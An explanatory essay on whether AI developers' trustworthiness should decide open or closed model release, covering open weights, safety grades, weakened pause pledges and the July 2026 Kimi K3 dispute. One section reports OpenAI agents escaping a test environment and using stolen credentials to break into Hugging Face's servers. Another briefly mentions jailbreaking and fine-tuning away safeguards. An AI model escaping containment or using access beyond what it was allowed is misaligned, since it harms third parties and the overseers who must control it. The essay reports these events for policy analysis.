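# Whether the trustworthiness of AI developers should decide if their models are released openly or kept closed

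## Open weights, closed access and the forms between them

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models have to decide who may use them and on what terms. Some publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. People have argued about this choice since at least 2019, when OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, held back its language model GPT-2 for nine months. In the summer of 2026 the argument reached the White House. Some people argue that nobody should rely on a handful of companies to resist the temptations of money and power, so everyone should have their models. Others argue that the decision should depend on what a model can do and what harm it could cause, regardless of who built it.

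### What a download contains

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is close to what the developer wants, and the final weights contain almost everything the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

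In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. Whoever downloads them can run the model on a private machine or a rented one, feed it confidential data without showing that data to the developer, and keep the same version for as long as they like. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model and can add abilities or remove safeguards. (Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.)

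Using open weights takes hardware, which is why Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, separate the release of a model from access to it. They estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000, not including the servers. A small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. Kimi K3 is far too big for that, so most people who want it will go through a hosting company. When Willison wrote about the release, seven hosts were offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Customers who have a dispute with one host can switch to another.

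The user of a closed model can choose only among hosts the developer approves. The developer keeps control of the weights, and the user sends requests and receives answers through an app or an online interface. According to Solaiman and colleagues, this arrangement lets the developer check who its users are, limit how much they request, watch for misuse and block an account at any time. The developer can also swap the underlying model without telling anyone.

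Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can transfer some of a closed model's abilities to an open one, even if the closed model's weights stay private. Developers often distill their own models. Google's small Gemma models, for example, are distilled from its larger Gemini, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). Distilling a competitor's model commonly breaks the competitor's terms of service.

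### Between open and closed

Several arrangements fall between a free download and a service open to any paying customer, such as giving access only to vetted partners. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave a small group access to Mythos, a model that is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a similar consortium called Daybreak. Until July 2026, the companies chose the members. Then, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the US government began to dictate who could use the newest models, although a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Vetted access is often the first step of a staged release, in which the developer later gives more people access or publishes the weights.

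Some developers announce a model and offer it as a service, then publish the weights later. The technology analyst firm RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days to publish them, while American developers often take a hundred or more, if they publish at all. RedMonk's analysts think safety reviews explained most of the early delays and commercial motives more likely explain the recent ones. The developer can still change its mind during the delay, but once it publishes the weights, the model is as open as one whose weights were released immediately.

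Licences can restrict how a model is used after its weights are published. Moonshot requires any company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Alibaba put a small version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence and the large version under terms that restrict commercial use. These restrictions work on firms that a rights holder can find and sue, but they do little to stop a person who downloads a model to misuse it. RedMonk also points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

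The same company may use several of these forms. OpenAI eventually opened GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and published the open-weight gpt-oss in 2025. Meta went from the open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, which it then promised to open but had not opened by early September 2026. "Open" and "closed" are therefore best used to describe a particular model's release, because they quickly go out of date as descriptions of companies.

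### Open weights and open source

Newspapers and politicians often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for much more than weights. In the Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James divides a model into training data, weights and code. An open-source developer publishes the weights, the training code, and either the data or a detailed account of how it assembled them. The purpose is to let people use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission.

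Hardly any prominent model meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report carried a licence that the Initiative approves, but Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) adds that this does not make them open-source AI. One exception is Olmo, which the research institute Ai2 published with the full training data and snapshots from different stages of training. Researchers used these to insert new facts into the data and watch the model memorise or forget them, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

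The gap matters to anyone who proposes openness as a remedy for distrust. Outsiders who have the weights can test how a model behaves and probe its inner workings, but they cannot find out what the developer trained it on or chose to leave out. The Open Source Initiative remarks that many people see these omissions as a reason for mistrust. The rest of the debate concerns open weights, since that is what companies publish.

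### Control after release

Both camps accept that publication is irreversible. Dozens of copies may exist within hours, and the developer has no means of calling them back. The companies behind Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights, concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic, which did not sign, makes the same point. The choice is lopsided as a result. A developer that keeps a model closed today can publish it next year, but one that publishes today cannot close it again. It can only withhold the next version. (Thieves could of course take the weights of a closed model, and that would be just as final.)

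A determined user can get around most safeguards on an open-weight model. Filters and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the download. Refusals trained into the model do, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that fine-tuning can remove them. They also mention jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model fails to refuse. Jailbreaking works on closed models too, but their developers can fix the weakness for every user at once. It is uncertain how long safeguards on open-weight models will remain this weak. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) set out sixteen unsolved technical problems and describe research on safety tools made for these models as limited, so better tools may yet come.

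The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. Solaiman and colleagues observe that someone with malicious aims can host a model locally, adapt it and produce harmful material without being monitored. This is most true of models that can run on hardware a person can own. A very large model usually runs in a data centre, where the hosting company could monitor its customers if it chose to or if the law required it.

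Users of a closed model face the reverse problem, because the developer can refuse, alter or withdraw the service. RedMonk reports that when the model-sharing platform Hugging Face came under attack in 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help with its defence, so the company turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. In October 2026, Anthropic altered its service to act against companies that were distilling its models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it stopped users from editing earlier turns in a conversation, banned tens of thousands of accounts, and acknowledged that some legitimate users might suffer.

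A closed model's developer can switch it off, and so can any government that can give the developer orders. Kitson reported in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) that a US export restriction forced Anthropic to halt for two weeks in June 2026, after which the government gave it limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. Neither the developer nor the government can switch off a copy on someone else's machine, although a government can still punish the person who runs it.

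### The events of July 2026

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its rivals. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cited unnamed sources describing a renewed push inside the US government to restrict Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have barred American access to them without a licence, and the White House considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans.

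The same week, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. RedMonk called the accusations unsubstantiated.

The industry's open letter, published on 24 July, urged policymakers not to restrict open weights, partly because openness may itself make AI safer. The version Nvidia posted had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google were missing at first but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and the total had passed 270 when Microsoft closed the list. On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently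 capable models, open or closed. Moonshot published the K3 weights that day, as planned.

Most of the participants had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market power, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of New York Times reporting.

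The administration did not impose a ban. After the industry protested, it turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it presented a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework does not cover open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports an explicit provision that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exemption may not last, because officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Zhou found that by mid-October the government had taken no Entity List action over the distillation allegations, while bills before Congress would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and the military.

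The government instead targeted the computing power used to build new models. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced American chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that access altogether, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The rule does not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

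Distrust of developers led people to opposite conclusions that summer. Officials who distrusted Moonshot wanted to restrict its open models. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, distrusted the leading closed developers. He accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors and called on the rest of Silicon Valley to defend open competition. Amodei's proposed tests would apply to capable models from any country. Should the form of a model's release depend on the developer's character (its competence, aims, incentives and accountability), the model's capability, or both?

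## What makes an AI developer trustworthy, and how developers have behaved

David Sacks may be right or wrong to distrust the leading closed developers, since their trustworthiness doesn't depend on his opinion of them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill drew this distinction between trust and trustworthiness in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks. O'Neill thinks it is a mistake to want more trust in general, since people can trust someone who is defrauding them, as Bernard Madoff's investors did. She thinks people should want institutions that deserve trust, and enough evidence to tell which ones do.

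O'Neill also insists on asking what a person is trusted to do. For example, she would trust a primary school teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. People rely on an AI developer to do several different things: test its models honestly, protect the model weights from theft, keep safeguards in place after launch, refrain from using its best models to gain power for itself, and keep its promises when doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

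How far a developer can be trusted with one of these jobs depends on its competence, its aims, its incentives (what it gains or loses by doing the job well) and its accountability (whether outsiders can discover a failure and make the company answer for it). Which of these is most likely to be lacking differs by job. Hardly any closed developer wants a competitor to steal its weights, so security depends mostly on competence and money. Honest testing also requires competence, but the incentives are worse because a bad result can delay a launch that the whole company is waiting for. A developer that wants to use AI to gain power is more dangerous if it is competent, and outsiders can see little of what a company does with its own models. Whether a developer keeps its promises depends mostly on its incentives. A developer that publishes its weights has fewer jobs afterwards, because it can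 no longer enforce safeguards on other people's copies, but it still has to test the model honestly before release.

Some writers treat secrecy itself as proof of untrustworthiness. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, call the corporate AI ecosystem "closed, and thus untrustworthy", because a handful of companies decide in secret, and for their own benefit, how to train their models and which questions the models may answer. They would rather rely on models like BLOOM, which a research collaboration built with freely licensed data and code. But secrecy doesn't prove that a company is untrustworthy, because the company may be doing its job well without others being able to tell. Secrecy does make a company less reliable over time, though, because nobody can punish failures they can't see.

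### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest attempt to grade developers on jobs like these. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

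| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
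| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A company can do much better in one category than in another. Alibaba earned a C- for current harms, where its models did better than reviewers expected on standard safety tests, but an F for risk assessment, because it gave reviewers little evidence that it had looked for dangerous abilities. Meta did better on risk assessment than on current harms. It tests more and has published a fuller safety framework, but reviewers marked it down for its record on child safety, which includes a $375 million jury finding. Someone who wants a model that seldom gives harmful answers might prefer Alibaba's, but Meta's documents have more information about whether the developer checked for dangerous abilities.

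Anthropic's record with the US military is similarly uneven. The company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Amodei later addressed the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use broke none of Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A developer may therefore be reliable in turning down contracts and still not know how its remaining customers use its model.

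The grades have serious limits, many of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. The institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, one of their most important jobs, because they rarely disclose how they do it. The institute also says its measures miss some harms, including concentration of power. A firm that does good work without disclosing it will look much like a firm that does nothing, which probably explains some of the low marks for DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which answered the questionnaire.

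Some indicators also reward agreement with a particular outlook. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and another records whether it completed the institute's questionnaire. Reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagreed. The difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is meaningless, but these weaknesses are less likely to explain the much larger gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and DeepSeek's 0.47.

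### Promises under competition

Several developers had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they would test for and what they would do if a model came too close to them. Some frameworks included a pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. In the finding that made the news, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges by the summer of 2026. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause alone with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and reviewers judged that Meta had moved in the same direction.

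Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raised the concern that the system of voluntary pledges had begun to erode before governments had anything durable to replace it. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, makes a similar charge in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It says that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments", but it describes no particular case.

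The companies that gave an answer cited competition. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. None has offered to go first, and all three say that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on terms that everyone could verify.

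These companies may have behaved this way because of pressure that anyone in their position would feel, rather than because they have bad leaders. Suppose a company pauses alone because its next model looks dangerous. Customers, staff and investors move to a rival, which builds a similar model a few months later with less care. The public still faces the danger, and the cautious company has lost its influence over how the industry handles it. A leader who cares only about safety could therefore sincerely decide to keep going. If every leader reasons this way, a promise to pause gives the public the least protection when a pause would matter most.

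A board can replace a dishonest chief executive, but the successor will face the same competitors and investors. For example, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, left in 2024 and said that its safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that August. Leike joined Anthropic, which had a stronger reputation for caution, but within two years Anthropic had weakened its pledge too.

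Four companies with different owners and leaders loosened the same kind of promise, which is decent evidence that incentives explain the change. Competition makes some promises very hard to keep, but it does not force a company to neglect safeguards that its rivals manage to pay for. xAI competes in the same market as Anthropic, yet reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors.

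### The argument over Anthropic

Anthropic presents itself as the company that puts safety first, which makes it an awkward case for anyone who hopes that well-meaning leaders will be enough. Some of its harshest critics, who also care about safety, argue that its leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, then released models that did. They also accuse the company of lobbying against strong regulation and doubt that its governance would hold up under serious pressure from investors. They say that unless its governance changes, employees and job applicants should treat Anthropic as an ordinary company racing to build more capable AI.

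Some people object that this case was written to lower trust in Anthropic, with too little attention to innocent explanations, mainly that leaders in a fast-moving field have to change their minds. Others find it implausible that the company's leaders are working together to deceive their own staff while pursuing profit. An OpenAI employee rejected the label "untrustworthy" for both companies, saying that events had forced everyone in the industry to revise their views. Defenders of the case replied that an organisation made up of many decent people can still be unreliable as a whole.

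The objections defend Anthropic's honesty better than its reliability. Someone who took a job because of a promise loses as much if the company later changes its mind as if it was lying all along. Honesty still matters for the future, because an honest company can give notice and explain why it is changing course, while a deceitful one will try to hide the change. Anthropic changed its pause commitment in a published policy, where critics could read it and complain. It is much harder to check what early investors understood from private conversations, so that part of the case against Anthropic deserves less weight. The argument for better governance holds either way, because a rule that leaders cannot rewrite on their own protects against both dishonesty and honest changes of mind.

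### The Hugging Face break-in and the dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

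As the agency describes it, this was a failure of competence. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in, but a developer that cannot contain a model during a test has failed at a basic part of testing. OpenAI did better on accountability, because it disclosed the incident and let outsiders investigate. Using evidence gathered before the break-in, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had already found a related gap in OpenAI's testing, because the company finished its external testing only "after some period of broad internal use". They credited OpenAI with being the only company to disclose this.

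The incident weakens any assumption that a closed model is contained. OpenAI had not released these agents for download, and the harm came from its own test. However, Hugging Face knew whom to hold responsible. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, sees value in having a liable party when a model hacks into a system, and reports that Hugging Face proposed a $100 million settlement. He was unimpressed by the proposal, which looked to him like a gift to Hugging Face's own platform. An attack by an anonymous user of a downloaded model might leave the victim with no one to seek compensation from.

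The investigation led to a second dispute. On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's first explanation for dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

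The researchers give a very different account, ABC News reports. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that the affair has made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

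Outsiders cannot yet decide between these accounts. It would help to know what information changed hands, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by employees who caused less trouble. Both could be partly true, because a company can have a sound confidentiality rule and still enforce it more strictly against critics. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, staff who deal with outside evaluators have learned that a misjudgement may get them fired, and some will probably share less. That is a loss, because evaluators depend on staff for much of what they learn.

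KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a similar dispute earlier in the year, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Two disputed dismissals do not prove that a company punishes dissent, but they show why a written policy is weak evidence. Of the nine graded companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a policy for whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing), yet reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought OpenAI's conduct fell short of its policy. They made the same complaint about Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba.

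### Developers that publish weights

Distrust of closed developers is no reason to trust open ones. In the table above, Meta has the highest grade among the companies known for publishing weights, a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral score lower, and none of the four has published a safety framework. That may exaggerate the difference for the Chinese companies, which work under state rules more than voluntary public policies, so the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. One reviewer still described deferring entirely to the government as "complete passivity" in the face of the most extreme risks.

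*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether open developers disclose more than closed ones, as one might expect. It scores thirteen companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Publishing the weights counts for only one of the 100.

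Companies' average transparency score was 41 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's public summary, explains that the team made several indicators stricter, so the new criteria account for part of the fall. Some companies' scores fell much more than the average. Meta's went from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, and Mistral's dropped by 37 points. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 in their first year on the index.

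Stanford CRFM reports that the five developers with open-weight flagship models outscored the eight with closed ones. The open group averages about 50 and the closed group about 35, but IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for the whole difference. The other three open developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, average about 30. IBM and AI21 sell mainly to businesses, as does Writer, the other developer in the top three, whose flagship model is closed. Customers' demands may explain more of the pattern than whether the weights are public.

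A company can score high on this index without behaving well, since it could run poor safety tests, describe them fully and collect the points. Scores also depend on effort. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than the six, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, whose information the researchers had to compile themselves. Still, Wan and colleagues conclude that the wide spread of scores mainly reflects how much each company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. The explanation from incentives is weakest here, because companies facing similar competition abandoned the same promises about pausing but made very different choices about what to disclose.

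Neither index covers Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 set off the dispute of July 2026, so people judging the company's trustworthiness that summer could not use either of the main public comparisons. Outsiders could download K3 and test it, but they could not learn which tests Moonshot had run without publishing the results.

### Who gains from each answer

Closed developers stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Sacks and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI replied that it sees open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but did not explain how that would work.

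Supporters of open models also have interests at stake. Artzi points out that Nvidia gains if many companies train and run models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips, and that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Academics, including Artzi himself, need open models for their research. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind. He suspects that China's open models serve its industrial policy, though he admits this is speculative. Schneier and Sanders recall that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta gave Llama away, admitted that it would eventually make money from its AI through advertising, premium models and fees for large-scale use.

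People with an interest in a claim have a motive to make it whether or not it is true, so their word alone is weaker evidence and the claim needs checking. But their interest does not affect evidence that other people can examine, and dismissing every interested party would exclude almost everyone in this debate. Amodei's claim that nobody can recall published weights suits Anthropic's business, but it is true. The companies behind Nvidia's open letter concede it even though it hurts their case, which makes their agreement stronger evidence than Amodei's own statement.

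The same test applies to Amodei's motives. His critics accuse him of criticising open models to protect Anthropic from cheaper competition. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he answers that a US ban on Chinese models would shield American companies without stopping criminals, and that such protection has never been his goal. The Decoder adds that he had warned about Anthropic's own models, which helped prompt government restrictions on them. That cost the company money, so it is some evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't show that he is right about the risks. For example, he argues that attackers could use a capable model for biological weapons within a short time while defences would take years to build, a claim that has to be judged on the findings of biologists and security researchers.

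People's interests also influence what they leave out. Artzi complains that both camps avoid the question of who will pay to train open models, which cost far more in hardware and energy than ordinary open-source software. If the distillation allegations are true, some open developers have relied on closed competitors to pay for part of the work. Nvidia has little reason to raise that problem, and Anthropic has little reason to dwell on what its customers lose when it withdraws a model.

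## The argument from distrust of developers to open release

Distrust of another AI developer, Google, led to the founding of OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. The founders' emails became public in 2024, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

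### OpenAI's founders

Altman began in June 2015 by proposing a foundation that would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, would decide what that meant in unclear cases. They would discuss what to publish as they went along. In November he suggested bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But he also wanted AI to empower individuals, and said this "distributed version of the future" seemed safest. His plan therefore responded to distrust of Google both by giving AI a better owner and by giving it to everyone.

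Musk pressed for giving AI to everyone. In December 2015 he sent Altman a draft announcement in which OpenAI would spread AI as widely as possible, "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". Two months later he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In answers he drafted for *Wired* in March 2016, Brockman explained that wide distribution might help because many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

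By then the founders had already heard the main objection, that publishing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. A correspondent whose name is redacted in the court records had raised it with Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, agreed about one case, a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow very suddenly. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, he reasoned, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

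OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had always understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) The emails support OpenAI on that point. However, the main text of its post ends the quotation just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

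The need for money pushed the founders further from openness. According to OpenAI, they realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than a non-profit could raise. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, gave Musk another reason to doubt the original plan. He wrote that a laboratory that kept publishing but could not match Google's spending might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

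OpenAI's founders had also come to distrust each other. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the company structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. All three had feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and the two saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk do the same. In the same letter they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk left the board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. In February 2023 the company wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", as quoted in a 2024 essay from the British policy institute Chatham House. The founders had looked for a better owner for AGI and ended up disputing who it should be, which is one reason some people would prefer that it have no owner.

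### Howard, the open letter and Konwinski

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made the fullest early statement of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license the developers of the most capable models. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee people will never use it to cause harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the whole model and could fine-tune it, study it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage over everyone else would grow.

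Howard expects some ambitious people in such a world to steal the weights or bribe someone for them, and others to spend the $100 million or so that he thought a leading model cost to train. Others would seek senior jobs at the companies that own the models or the government departments that license them. He predicts that organisations founded with good intentions would end up in the hands of people who are expert at chasing profits, so his argument does not depend on the character of the people who run the companies today.

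Howard argued that if AI stopped improving, ordinary liability law could deal with misuse and licensing would be a nuisance, but if AI became the most powerful technology in history, licensing would put it in very few hands. He added that society had time to learn before regulating, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1%. That estimate looks far too low in late 2026, which weakens his case for waiting. It also makes his warning about concentrated control more relevant, because that warning applies if AI becomes powerful.

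The industry letter of July 2026 puts more weight on accidents, and its argument applies even to developers with good intentions. Its signatories wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure, where one model's breakdown brings down everything that relies on it. They believe that open weights would let a large community of researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software.

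OpenAI and Google both signed the letter, even though their best models are closed. Signing required little of them. In the version that Microsoft posted, the signatories ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models, but no signatory is asked to publish anything.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, is more concerned with who has the right to decide. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski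 thinks the real problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", but he also rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a research commons, meaning a shared institution that has public and philanthropic money, enough computing power to work at the frontier, and access to the best models.

### The six premises

Few people who argue from distrust to openness spell out every step. A complete version would run as follows:

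1. Somebody will build very capable AI.
2. If it is closed, its developer controls who uses it and how.
3. Developers' incentives make serious abuse or neglect of that control likely.
4. Publishing the weights removes much of that control.
5. Publishing the weights does less harm than it prevents.
6. No better remedy is available.

Therefore, developers should publish the weights of very capable models.

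Altman's first email begins with premise 1. The argument needs this premise because anyone who thought the world could refrain from building such AI might prefer that. Premise 2 is close to true by definition, but the amount of control varies. Amodei claims that closed models are safer because developers can revoke access. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, responds that a company can cut off only its own customers. This point is also relevant to the fear of concentrated power, because a developer with close rivals has much less control than one that is a year ahead of everyone else and has something nobody can get elsewhere.

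Developers' past conduct gives premise 3 some support, though the evidence of neglect under competition is better than the evidence of deliberate abuse of power. Premise 5 compares two harms, so it needs evidence about both. Premise 6 depends on whether auditors, regulators or courts could do the same job.

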